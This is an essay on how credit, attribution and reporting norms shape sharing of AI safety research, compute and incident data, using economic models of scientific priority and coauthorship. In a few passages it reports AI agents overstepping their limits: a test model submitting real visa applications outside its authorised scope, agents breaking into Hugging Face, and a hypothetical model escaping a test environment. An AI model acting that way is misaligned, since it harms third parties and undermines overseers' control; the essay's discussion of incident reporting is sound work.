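# Credit, Attribution and Reporting Norms for Shared AI Safety Research, Compute and Incident Data

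## What is shared, who shares it, and what credit means

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or actions that nobody authorised. The field relies on three shared resources: research findings, computing power ("compute") and records of things that went wrong ("incident data"). Frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold a large part of all three. Many people who want to study these systems work at universities, nonprofits and government institutes, and foundations fund some of their work. These outside researchers depend on pools, which are stocks of research, compute or incident data that several parties supply and several parties use.

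People who share research, compute or incident data usually aren't paid by those who use it, but they can get recognition. Customs vary a good deal on who is named on a paper, whom its authors thank, who can trace a dataset back to its source, and who hears about an incident and how soon. These customs can affect whether people contribute and how useful their contributions are.

### Three pools

Joint papers are the most visible pool. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months. Of the paper's 22 authors, Jakub Pachocki works for OpenAI, and Jack Clark and Anton Korinek list its direct competitor Anthropic as an affiliation. Korinek also lists the University of Virginia. Most of the rest come from universities and policy institutes. *The 2026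 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that grew out of a meeting in May 2026, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its opening pages group them into a steering committee, writing coordinators, a secretariat and other contributors.

The Singapore agenda calls research on managing AI's risks an "area of mutual interest" for competitors, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. The previous edition, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), drew a comparison with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for aircraft orders but collaborate on safety information and standards because an accident hurts the whole industry. This reasonably explains why a laboratory might lose little by giving away a safety finding. It doesn't explain who will pay to produce the finding, since each laboratory would benefit about as much if a rival paid.

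Outside researchers get compute mostly as a loan or a gift. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, runs a cluster of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. According to CAIS's *Compute Cluster*, the center lends these GPUs free of charge to approved safety projects because many researchers outside industry can't afford to run large models.

The third resource is information about incidents. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised scope; a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a recent case in which Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications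 across May and August. The department processed none of them, but the case is still an incident and not a near miss because the model acted outside its authorised scope. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuous, voluntary exchange among several parties. An incident report is a formal, one-way notice to an authority after a defined event, usually required by law. The Forum is an industry body, and its own exchange is voluntary. Since March 2025, its six member companies (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have had an agreement to share confidential information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities,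 not just incidents. The Forum also argues that near misses and other early warnings should be shared through voluntary channels, because a legal duty to report every anomaly would make serious cases hard to pick out.

Both routes are growing. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reported that the Open Secure AI Alliance plans a second exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. According to Hoefer, a White House task force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process.

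Practitioners seem to want better sharing of information and incidents. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible AI security projects. Such sharing ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The group is too small to represent the field. Some of the authors do work for companies that sell security services, but the commercial interests they disclose concern other recommendations, such as auditing and adversarial testing.

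### Public goods, club goods and GPU-hours

Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the supplier can keep people out. Everyone can use a public good at once, and nobody can be excluded from it. A published safety finding comes close, because many laboratories can apply it at the same time, including those that have never published anything. One member's use of a club good also leaves no less for the others, but non-members can be excluded. A confidential report inside the Forum's exchange is a club good, since all six companies can act on the same warning but other developers never see it.

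A GPU-hour is neither of these, but an ordinary private good. If one team trains a model on a chip between noon and one o'clock, no other team can use that chip for that hour. This is true even when the GPU-hour is free, as it is at CAIS. The competition for chips is clearest before conference deadlines, when users may find it impossible to reserve GPUs in advance, according to CAIS's *New Project Approval Form*.

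Free-riding means using a pool without contributing a fair share to it, and what it looks like depends on the good.

- With published research, a free-rider reads everyone's findings and publishes none of its own. Nobody can stop it, and its reading costs the authors nothing. The damage comes earlier, when a laboratory decides not to do the work because someone else might.
- In a members' exchange, a free-rider collects the other members' warnings and sends none back. The others can in principle expel it, provided they notice. That is hard, because a quiet member may simply have had a quiet year.
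- On a shared cluster, a free-rider takes hours that another team needed and then reports nothing useful, or spends them on work the lender never meant to support. Here the provider has a strong hand. It can ask for a proposal first and close the account afterwards.

Credit therefore serves a different purpose in each pool. Researchers who publish a finding cannot charge the people who use it, so recognition is one of the few rewards they get. A compute provider can make recognition a condition of access. Members of a confidential exchange mostly go without public recognition, and they stay because they expect others to reciprocate and because the warnings themselves are valuable.

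One organisation can supply more than one kind of good. Speaking for the Forum in congressional-style testimony in June, Meserole (2026) said that the Forum publishes material on risks and safety practices on its website and also maintains a private channel.

There are both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy in the private channel. A working method for getting past a model's safeguards helps attackers as well as defenders, and in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum describes some of its material as too sensitive to release for that reason. Outsiders may still benefit indirectly when a member fixes a flaw in a model they use.

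A report to an authority benefits other developers only if the authority passes the lesson on. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, argues that current regimes do not reliably do this. It points out that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved.

### Credit and the records behind it

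Credit is the benefit a contributor gets from recognition, such as reputation, jobs, citations, funding or public trust. Attribution is the record that links a piece of work, a resource or an event to whoever produced it. Contributors to an ordinary scientific paper get both together, so people tend to treat them as one thing.

A contribution statement is a note in a paper saying which author did what, so it gives credit more precisely than a byline. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attempt research that human authors had already done. Their statement separates the people who conceived the project from those who built the agents, and lists seven others who helped analyse the agents' logs. An employer looking for someone who can read such logs would learn much more from the statement than from the byline.

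Contributors can also receive credit without having their individual answers attributed to them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and those who served on the panel could appear as authors. The core team collected their answers anonymously and reported them only in aggregate, so readers cannot connect a panellist to a particular judgement. The team presents this as a way to limit the influence of anyone's commercial interests. Aggregation does dilute a single slanted answer, but anonymity also prevents readers from spotting one.

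A confidential report can provide attribution without public credit. Suppose a laboratory privately notifies a regulator that one of its models has escaped a test environment. The regulator knows who sent the report and can ask follow-up questions, so the attribution is complete. But the laboratory earns no public credit for its candour, because the public doesn't know about the report. It may earn some goodwill with the regulator, which is valuable but will not impress customers or job applicants.

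An acknowledgement is a statement in a publication thanking a funder, compute provider or helper who is not an author. It gives less credit than authorship and requires less of the person thanked. Gekker and colleagues thank seven advisers by name but add that they "do not necessarily endorse all statements in this paper", since readers can easily mistake thanks for agreement. They also thank unnamed people from government, academia and the frontier laboratories who helped shape the priorities, but who cannot list this credit on a CV. Companies can be thanked too. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) thank Google DeepMind for publishing its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, because the publication made their review possible.

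A reporting norm is a rule or custom about what contributors and users of a shared resource must disclose, to whom, and when. For incidents involving AI agents, there is no settled custom yet. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reported figures from Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security and keeps a ledger of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 12% of the disclosures identified the exact model and version, and 24% fully explained the root cause. The ledger can include only incidents that became public, so it cannot show how many were never disclosed. Legal rules also differ. OpenAI notified EU authorities after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, while Californian officials said the same event fell below the state's threshold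 for mandatory reporting.

A tracing requirement requires users to record where shared data, compute or results came from and what they made with them. It differs from a limit on use, such as the rule that members of the Forum's exchange may apply what they receive only to listed safety purposes. Such a limit is hard to check unless recipients also record where the information went. Tracing takes time, and the person who keeps the records is often not the one who benefits from them.

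### A detector with four backers

Few studies measure credit norms in AI safety. Bylines, acknowledgements and access rules are easy to collect and show what the customs are, but not whether different customs would have brought in more research, compute or reports. Most measurements come from other sciences, aviation and cybersecurity, where contributors face different rewards and risks. A hypothetical case makes it easier to see which of those findings might apply to AI safety.

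Suppose a university team builds a detector of unsafe behaviour by AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps with little supervision. The detector reads the log of an agent's actions and flags any that go beyond what the user authorised. A foundation pays the team's salaries through a grant, and a compute provider lends the team GPUs to train the detector. A frontier laboratory supplies logs from real incidents after de-identification, the removal of details that would reveal who filed a report or whom it concerns.

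The team agrees to keep the logs confidential and to record which logs went into each version of the detector. It will publish the detector's code and a paper. The project thus turns GPU-hours that nobody else can use and logs that only insiders may read into something close to a public good.

The university team hopes for publications and citations that lead to jobs and the next grant. The foundation wants to show that its money produced safety work that would not otherwise have existed. The compute provider wants a visible list of good papers whose experiments ran on its machines. The laboratory wants a detector that works on its own agents and some public trust for having helped, without having its customers' data or its most embarrassing failures published.

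The laboratory also decides which logs the team sees, as happens in real investigations. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, documented the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, and then began to examine incidents at Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that companies under such scrutiny keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and what reaches the public.

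The four parties' hopes start to conflict when the team drafts its acknowledgements. If the paper names the laboratory, the laboratory gets its thanks, but every reader learns that it had enough incidents to train a detector on. Leaving the name out protects the laboratory's privacy, but then it doesn't gain the public trust it hoped for. Other researchers also can't tell whose agents the detector was trained on, which is the first thing they would need to know before relying on it for their own agents.

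## When the prospect of credit makes sharing worthwhile

A simple public-goods game shows how credit can overcome the temptation to leave safety research to others. Its numbers are only illustrative and measure research benefits, costs and reputation on a single scale.

Five laboratories would each gain b = 4 from a particular finding, and any of them could produce and publish it at a cost of c = 10. Sharing it is worth 20 to the group, twice the cost, but the laboratory that does the work gains only 4, so nobody does it. If each laboratory contributed one such finding, each would have a net gain of 10. But a laboratory that let the other four contribute and did nothing itself would gain 16.

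Now suppose that the author also expects credit worth r, which arrives with probability q. A laboratory shares when

b + qr > c

With r = 8 and q = 0.9, the left side is 4 + 7.2 = 11.2, so the laboratory shares. With q = 0.7, it is 4 + 5.6 = 9.6, so the laboratory does not share. The threshold is q = 0.75. The reward is the same in both cases, and only the author's confidence of getting it differs. That confidence falls if a rival might publish first, if users tend not to cite what they use, or if a long byline makes it unclear who did the work.

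The inequality treats doing the research and publishing it as one decision. A laboratory that has already produced a finding for its own use keeps its 4 whether or not it publishes. It only has to weigh qr against the cost of publication, which includes writing the paper and any advantage this gives rivals. Most formal work on sharing in science concerns the advantage to rivals.

### Models of the race to publish

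In 1610 Galileo saw what we now know to be Saturn's rings and announced the sighting as an anagram, so that he could later prove he had been first without telling his rivals what he had seen. *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen 2017) uses this story to show how old the concern with priority is. Under the priority rule, the first person to publish a discovery gets all the credit for it, so sharing unfinished work can help a competitor publish first. Yet in surveys Heesen cites, over 90% of scientists recognised a norm of sharing their results widely. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the "communist" norm, meaning only that findings belong to the community.

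Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, explains the norm of sharing as a contract that every competitor would be willing to sign. In his model, each research programme has some chance of eventually making a discovery, and only the first to make it gets credit. Sharing information raises these chances or brings the discovery forward. If it helps all programmes equally, two programmes that would both have succeeded anyway keep the same odds of beating each other. Each programme still gains, because sharing makes it less likely that none of them succeeds.

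A small example (again with invented numbers) shows why they need a contract. Two teams each have a 50% chance of ever solving a problem, and if both would solve it, each is equally likely to be first. Receiving the other team's results raises a team's chance of solving it to 60%. One team's chance of winning the credit is then:

| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Team shares | 42% | 35% |
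| Team withholds | 45% | 37.5% |

Both teams prefer everyone sharing (42%) to nobody sharing (37.5%), but each improves its own chances by withholding, whatever its rival does. On Strevens's account, scientists escape this prisoner's dilemma because they expect each other to share and may punish those who don't.

Heesen argues that scientists often don't need the contract, because they can publish a large discovery in stages and claim credit for each. In his Intermediate Results Game, two or more scientists work through the same stages in a fixed order. The time each stage takes is random, and a scientist's chance of finishing in the next hour doesn't depend on how long she has already spent. Whoever finishes a stage can publish the result or keep it secret. Publishing earns the credit for that stage and any earlier unpublished ones, but lets everyone else start on the next stage. Keeping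 the result secret gives the scientist a head start, but she risks losing the credit to someone who catches up.

His main assumption, which he calls Proportional Credit, is about the credit for a stage divided by the time a scientist expects to need for it. For every scientist, that rate must be at least as high for an earlier stage as for a later one:

r₁/t₁ ≥ r₂/t₂

When this holds, rational scientists who care only about credit publish every stage as soon as they finish it, and no other pattern of behaviour is stable. Heesen also proves that scientists who don't work this out, but occasionally try the other strategy and keep it if it earns them more credit, will nearly always end up sharing.

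Two of his examples show the effect of the assumption. In the first, two equally hard stages are worth 16 units of credit each, and one scientist works three times as fast as the other. If both publish each result at once, the fast scientist can expect 24 units and the slow one 8. If the fast scientist withholds her first result, her expected credit drops to 23.25, so even she does better by publishing.

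In the second example the scientists are equally fast, but the second stage takes only a third as long as the first and still earns 16. Whoever finishes the first stage can now probably finish the second before the rival catches up. A scientist earns 17 by withholding when the rival publishes, but only 15 by publishing when the rival withholds. Both therefore withhold and expect 16 each, the same as if both had shared, but at these speeds the project takes about 19% longer on average than it would with sharing.

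Heesen concedes that real credit may not follow his assumption. Scientists tend to reward a result for its social value rather than its difficulty, and whoever "puts it all together" at the end may get a larger share. Publishing early can also hurt the scientist who does it. Schawlow and Townes published the theory behind the laser and then lost the race to build one, at least partly because their paper spurred other teams.

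Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, studied essentially the same game to find out how someone designing the rewards could get people to share partial progress. The simplest answer is to pay for each stage in proportion to its difficulty. But when the stages form a single line and some competitors are simply better than others at everything, a rougher match is enough:

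r₁/t₁ ≥ α × r₂/t₂

Here α is the strongest competitor's share of the total ability in the race, which is one half with two equal competitors. In Heesen's second example, Proportional Credit would require the slow first stage to earn 24 of the 32 units, while the looser condition requires only a little over 19.

If one team has 80% of the ability, it will probably finish the next stage before anyone catches up, so α rises to 0.8 and there is much less room for error. With five equal teams, an α of 0.2 is enough to keep any single team sharing, but Banerjee and colleagues find that α must be 0.8 to ensure that a group of four can't profit by sharing only among themselves. Private exchanges between leading AI companies are groups of this kind. When a project branches, so that teams can choose among several open tasks, the looser condition is not enough and earlier tasks must earn their full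 proportional share.

The same paper shows how much time can be lost when only the last stage is rewarded, because every team then withholds its results. Suppose five equal teams face 20 stages, each of which takes one team a month on average. They finish in about 4 months if they share, but if they all work in secret, the first team needs about 15 months. The real gap is probably smaller, because the model assumes that five teams working on the same stage solve it five times as fast as one, and real teams often repeat each other's mistakes.

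All of this assumes that the competitors are already working on the problem. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) lets scientists stay out and do other work instead, and finds that sharing partial results can then slow progress. In one example, two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, study how a disease jumped from songbirds to ducks. Both work on the first stage and publish the result immediately. Elton is the weaker of the two. If he must give up 5 units to enter the second stage, he expects a small gain and continues. If he must give up 6, he expects a small loss and drops out. Daniela then needs 60% longer on average to finish the second stage than the two of them would have needed together. If journals had accepted only the complete solution, someone like Elton might have stayed to the end.

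### Safety findings and capability findings

Applied to AI laboratories, the models seem to imply, conveniently, that companies should want to share safety findings and keep capability findings to themselves. A capability finding makes an AI model better at its tasks, and most of the reward for it comes at the end, when a company has a product to sell.

Suppose that two equal laboratories face two equally long stages. Publishing the idea behind a new model earns 4 units, and launching the model earns 28. If both would publish, each expects 16, but a laboratory that keeps the idea secret while its rival is willing to publish expects 18.5, so both keep it secret. A safety finding earns its credit when it is published, and it doesn't bring anyone closer to launching the model. In Strevens's terms, it doesn't change the odds of winning, so every laboratory that cares at all about safety should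 be willing to promise to share such findings.

The argument works for some findings. If a laboratory discovers that a common test fails to detect a certain kind of unsafe behaviour, publishing the flaw probably won't help a rival sell more.

It breaks down when a safety method also improves the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research and is now a standard way of making chatbots useful. The detector of unsafe agent behaviour described earlier could also become commercially valuable, because customers who trust a detector will let agents work unsupervised for longer and will pay for that. A laboratory with a poor detector would gain a lot from a rival's good one and have little to offer in return.

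Uneven gains like these matter more than whether a finding has a commercial use. If a method improved everyone's product by the same amount, Strevens's contract would still hold. But if an exchange raises only the rival's chance of success, from 50% to 60%, the other team's chance of winning falls from 37.5% to 35%, as it would if that team had shared and received nothing. A laboratory that believes it is ahead, as companies leading a race usually do, will expect an exchange to reduce its chance of winning in this way.

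Universities often lose out in such exchanges. An essay in Nautilus describes models by Wu in which companies learn from academic findings but academics can rarely learn from companies. One possible remedy is the scheme in *How to Incentivize Data-Driven Collaboration Among Competing Parties* (2016), which blurs the pooled data so that whoever contributed the most data still gets the most credit. This could persuade a leading laboratory to join, but the blurring would make the data less useful for finding rare failures.

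The other half of the claim, about capability findings, also has exceptions. The models apply equally to safety and capability findings, so they predict open sharing of capability research wherever each step earns enough credit of its own and no single team dominates. With ten equal laboratories instead of two, α falls to 0.1, and the 4 units for publishing the idea would be enough.

The models also treat a team as a single scientist. In a company, the researcher whose name is on the paper gets much of the credit, while the company bears the loss if a competitor uses the result. So b + qr may exceed c for the researcher but not for the manager who has to approve the paper. A larger r for the researcher won't change the manager's decision unless the company also benefits, for example by hiring better people.

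The race models also do not explain who will do the safety work in the first place. Strevens, Heesen, and Banerjee and colleagues all assume competitors who already want to solve the problem. A laboratory deciding whether to study a neglected failure is closer to Elton's position or to the five-laboratory game. Easy sharing may only make it more willing to wait for someone else to publish.

### What second place costs

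Researchers can measure how much credit depends on being first, at least in fields with good records. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) does so in structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require these teams to upload their structures to the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps them hidden for two to six months until publication. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams independently deposited the same structure before any of them could see the others' work. These races involved about 5% of all projects.

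Papers that lost a race received 21% fewer citations than those that won and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. This penalty is far from the winner-take-all rule in the models, since the losing paper still got 44% of the citations that the two papers received between them. The losing scientists' later work also received 20% fewer citations, with a drop of 34% for novices and 16% for veterans.

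Hill and Stein did not randomise who won, and better teams might win more often. They checked this against the teams' records and found the outcomes hard to predict, with unknown laboratories beating famous ones and the reverse. They also asked 822 structural biologists what they thought would happen to them:

| | What scientists expected | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rival publishing first after submission | 27% | 3% |
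| Chance of still publishing afterwards | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the first row by the third gives the expected loss. These scientists feared losing about 16% of their citations, but the expected loss calculated from the records was around 0.6%. An author in the five-laboratory game would make a similar mistake by estimating q at 0.7 when it is really 0.9, and so withholding a finding worth sharing. Telling people the true odds could be easier than offering them a bigger reward.

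Still, the study measures the penalty for coming second, not whether fear of it stops people from sharing. The two are probably connected, since 80% of the biologists said they rarely or never circulate a paper before a journal publishes it. But a softer penalty makes helping a rival less risky and also gives a scientist less reason to rush to publish.

Credit also depends on a laboratory's reputation. When a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one to a result, it received 65% of the two papers' citations, but an obscure laboratory that came first received only 46%. A small AI safety group may therefore expect less credit for publishing a result than a frontier laboratory would get for the same one.

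Protein structures have one right answer, so a second paper does little more than confirm the first. Two teams that study deceptive behaviour in AI models will usually choose different models and tests, so their papers are probably less interchangeable and the penalty for publishing second is probably smaller. But AI research moves faster, and no comparable archive records who was working on what.

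Raising the reward for being first can also make research less reliable. In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, a simulated population of scientists drifted towards smaller samples and less reliable findings when priority earned the credit. The harm was smaller when second-place results earned more. Some journals now give authors a grace period during which they will still consider a paper after a rival's has appeared. Reducing the advantage of being first seems sensible for safety results, since a laboratory that relies on a hurried test of its model may be worse off than one that knows it has no test.

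### Sharing during the work or at the end

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested what happens when people have to share unfinished work. They ran a two-week contest on TopCoder, a platform for programming competitions, in which 733 mathematicians, programmers and scientists tried to improve an algorithm for computational biology. They randomly assigned participants to large, separate groups. Under intermediate disclosure, the platform immediately posted every solution for the rest of the group to inspect and reuse. Under final disclosure, it kept solutions hidden until the contest ended. In both cases, participants earned prizes based on how their solutions ranked within their group.

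Intermediate disclosure led to better solutions at lower cost. Participants copied what worked, and performance rose smoothly, but they tried fewer approaches. According to Innovation Growth Lab's *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, a summary of the experiment, final disclosure brought in more entrants, more effort and more independent experimentation, though much of that effort went into poor approaches. Sharing early therefore reduced duplicated work but also weakened the incentive to contribute. Banerjee and colleagues' model shows a similar narrowing, with all the teams crowding onto the same task once everyone shares.

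The experiment had few groups because each had to be large enough to resemble a whole population of inventors. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against assuming that early disclosure will produce better solutions elsewhere, and they are more confident in the trade-off between reuse and incentives. Nobody in the contest chose whether to share, so the results are evidence about how sharing affects a field, and much weaker evidence about whether credit can persuade someone to share.

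The trade-off suggests different disclosure rules for different AI safety problems. The Innovation Growth Lab concludes that early disclosure is likely more useful when people already have an approach that works, and that final disclosure may be better when they have none. Laboratories repairing the same well-understood weakness in their filters should probably exchange fixes as they go. Nobody has a settled method for telling whether a model is hiding its intentions, so teams working on that problem might do better to pursue their own ideas for a while before comparing results.

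Money can also replace credit as the reason to share early. More than a thousand scientists in the Human Genome Project agreed to release their gene sequences within 24 hours of finding them in return for stable funding. A funder can impose this condition on researchers who depend on its grants, but not on a frontier laboratory that pays for its own work.

### Badges for open data

Heesen's result covers only work that is substantial enough to publish. Raw data, failed experiments and details of method usually earn no credit on their own, and he notes that scientists share them much less. He suggests giving credit for these smaller contributions too. Journals have tried a simple version of this by printing a badge on articles when researchers make the underlying data public. The badge studies come closer than any other evidence in this section to testing the sharing inequality directly, because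 a badge changes r without changing the research, but their results conflict.

Kidwell and colleagues (2016), in *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices*, studied the journal *Psychological Science*, which began offering badges in January 2014. Before then, fewer than 3% of its articles reported open data. Afterwards 23% did, and the share reached 39% in the first half of 2015. Comparison journals without badges showed no such change. Kidwell and colleagues also found that articles with a badge were more likely to have data that were available, correct, usable and complete than articles that reported open data without a badge.

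Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020) ran a randomised trial, *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?*, at a medical journal. They took 160 articles and emailed all the authors about sharing their data. Half of the emails offered a badge for doing so. Each group shared just two datasets.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies were designed. *Psychological Science* changed other reporting rules when it introduced badges, and psychologists were then arguing intensely about findings that nobody could replicate. Authors who already favoured open data may also have started sending their papers there. Comparison journals can't rule out these explanations, because they didn't adopt the new rules and may not have attracted the same authors. The trial deserves more weight because randomisation rules them out.

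But the trial had only two datasets in each group, so it could easily have missed an effect even if badges doubled or tripled the rate of sharing. It also tested only a private offer made to authors whose research was already complete, whereas authors at *Psychological Science* could see badges on their colleagues' articles and plan for one from the start. The share of open articles there kept climbing for more than a year, as one would expect if a custom were spreading through the field. A trial that randomises individual articles within one journal can't detect that, since both groups of authors read the same journal.

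The effort of sharing also differed. A psychologist can often post anonymous answers from a laboratory task in an afternoon. Medical researchers may need to get their patients' consent, go through an ethics review and carefully remove anything that could identify a patient. In the inequality, a badge adds a small amount to qr, which can be enough for an author who is already close to sharing but does almost nothing for one who faces a large c.

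A frontier laboratory deciding whether to release logs from its own incidents is in much the same position as the medical researchers. Its staff would have to remove customers' data by hand, and being named could expose the company to legal claims. A badge or a line of thanks is unlikely to outweigh that work and risk. The academic team that built a detector from those logs faces far less of both when it releases its own code and test results, so a modest amount of extra credit might well persuade it to share them.

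## Dividing credit for joint safety research

The race models treat a team as one scientist, but each coauthor of a joint paper needs a share of the credit. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (Handfield and Zollman, 2025) points out that bylines and citation counts drive hiring, promotion and grants. Publications can also help someone get a US O-1A visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability. Applicants without a major international award usually have to show at least three of eight kinds of evidence, one of which is authorship of scholarly articles. A junior researcher on a mentored fellowship, which may last only a few months, might have just one paper to show the next employer.

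Suppose four people write a paper on a detector of unsafe agent behaviour. A fellow trained the detector, a professor had the idea and supervised, an engineer built the software that tests it, and a laboratory employee removed customers' data from the logs. The byline lists only their names, so someone who wanted to hire the engineer couldn't tell which of the four built the software.

### Equal shares and full credit

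*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies teams in which everyone can see the team's output but nobody can see how hard each member worked. In a simple version with four authors, each author's effort e adds e to the value of the paper and costs that author e²/2. The efficient effort is 1 per author, because any further work costs more than it adds. The paper is then worth 4 and the work costs 2 in total, so the group gains 2.

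If the four authors split the paper's value equally, each gets back only a quarter of what their own effort adds. Each therefore chooses effort e = 0.25, which maximises e/4 − e²/2. The paper is worth 1 instead of 4, and the group's gain falls from 2 to 0.875.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) works through Holmstrom's proof that no way of dividing exactly what a team produces can sustain efficient effort. At the efficient point, an author who slacks off slightly saves about as much effort as the paper loses in value. To deter this, the author's reward has to fall by at least that amount. Since nobody knows who slacked off, all four authors' rewards have to fall by that much, for a total of at least four times what the paper lost. That is impossible if the rewards always add up to the paper's value.

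The solution is to let some of the value go to waste. Suppose each of four authors gets 0.8 if the paper is worth at least 4, and nothing otherwise. Full effort subtracts 0.5 from an author's payoff, so each author gains 0.3 by working and nobody benefits from doing less. The remaining 0.8 of the paper's value goes to none of them. Holmstrom concluded that teams can benefit from an outsider who can hold back rewards in this way. A conference does something similar when it rejects a weak paper, since none of the authors then gets credit for it. The arrangement is fragile, though, because if three authors stop working, the fourth can't reach the target with a reasonable amount of effort and may as well stop too.

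*How to share it out* (2017) offers a gentler remedy, showing that even a noisy ranking of who worked hardest is enough to restore efficient effort under fairly general conditions. A byline in order of contribution is such a ranking. In a company, a manager can do the ranking, but coauthors usually have to agree on it among themselves.

Credit also differs from money in that the shares don't have to add up to the value of the paper. A hiring committee can give each of the four authors full credit for it. Each author then chooses e = 1, which solves the effort problem.

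The problem with giving every author full credit is that existing authors lose nothing by adding names. Four authors can give a friend who did no work a paper, whereas under equal shares this would cut each of their shares from 25% to 20%. Full credit also gives them no reason to leave out an engineer who contributed, and the offer of authorship can attract contributors, as when Saeri and colleagues let members of their expert panel appear as authors. But readers eventually notice that a listed author may have done very little.

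In *Markets for Scientific Attribution*, Gans and Murray (2014) describe a "vicious cycle of devaluation" in which authorship gives researchers little reason to work, so readers treat it as weak evidence of work. In the four-author example, each author's effort always equals the fraction of the paper's value that readers credit to them. If readers halve that fraction because the byline is long, authors halve their effort, which makes the lower credit accurate.

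### How a field settles on an order

Some fields list authors by contribution. Economists and mathematicians often list them alphabetically, and many biologists put the senior author last. Handfield and Zollman built one model of how these customs arise and another of how they affect collaboration.

In the first model, two researchers called Junior and Senior must agree on a rule for ordering their names before they start. They can list the main contributor first or use a fixed order, which always lists Junior first. Negotiations fail only when Junior demands the fixed order and Senior demands order by contribution. If each offers the rule that favours the other, they toss a coin.

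A joint paper is worth 1 + ĉ, where ĉ is the value that working together adds. Without an agreement, the two researchers publish separately and earn a total of 1. Readers know the custom and how much each researcher can be expected to contribute, and they divide the credit accordingly. But there is a small chance (10% in the main examples) that they give it all to whoever is listed first, and a smaller chance (5%) that they give it all to Senior because of Senior's reputation. The bias towards first authors makes the two disagree. Without either bias, each would expect the same credit under both rules.

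Over time, researchers adopt whichever demand earns them more credit. Either custom can become stable, but the fixed order that favours Junior is more likely to do so if Senior usually does most of the work. Suppose Senior's usual share is 80%. Senior loses 0.8ĉ when a negotiation fails and Junior loses only 0.2ĉ, so seniors learn faster to accept the fixed order. Evolutionary game theorists call it the Red King effect when the side that adapts more slowly gets the better deal.

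This might explain why senior scientists who run large laboratories so often come last on their own papers. It works less well for alphabetical order, as Handfield and Zollman concede, since people named Zhang don't have more to lose from a failed project than people named Anderson. (Their own byline is alphabetical, with a footnote that authors "may or may not be listed in alphabetical order".)

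### Why some pairs publish separately

In the second model, the field already has a custom. Junior and Senior have finished their work and know exactly what share each did. Either can still withdraw, and then each publishes alone and gets credit for exactly that share. Handfield and Zollman leave out both biases here.

With a fixed order, readers can only credit each author with the share they expected, μ. An author who actually did a share c withdraws if

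c > μ(1 + ĉ)

Handfield and Zollman call this "main contributor resentment". One author did much more than readers expect, and the byline can't show it.

When order follows contribution, readers credit the first author with b, the average share of someone who did more than half. The second author gets credit for 1 − b. If the first author's actual share is c, the collaboration breaks down in either of two cases:

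- c > b(1 + ĉ), because the first author did so much that even first place is too little credit.
- 1 − c > (1 − b)(1 + ĉ), because the second author did nearly as much as the first but looks like a minor partner.

The second case is "second contributor resentment". According to the paper's abstract, both kinds of resentment arise when order ignores contribution, but in the model this kind arises only when order reflects contribution.

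To see how the rules compare, suppose that every split of the work is equally likely and that collaboration adds 20% (ĉ = 0.2). Readers then expect each author to do half, and expect a first author in the contribution-based order to have done 75%. Applying the conditions gives:

| Share of the main contributor | Fixed order | Order by contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | Publish together | Second author withdraws |
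| 60–70% | Main contributor withdraws | Second author withdraws |
| 70–90% | Main contributor withdraws | Publish together |
| 90–100% | Main contributor withdraws | Main contributor withdraws |

Only 20% of pairs publish together when author order is fixed, compared with 40% when it follows contribution. Even so, a pair who split the work 55–45 would be better off with the fixed order.

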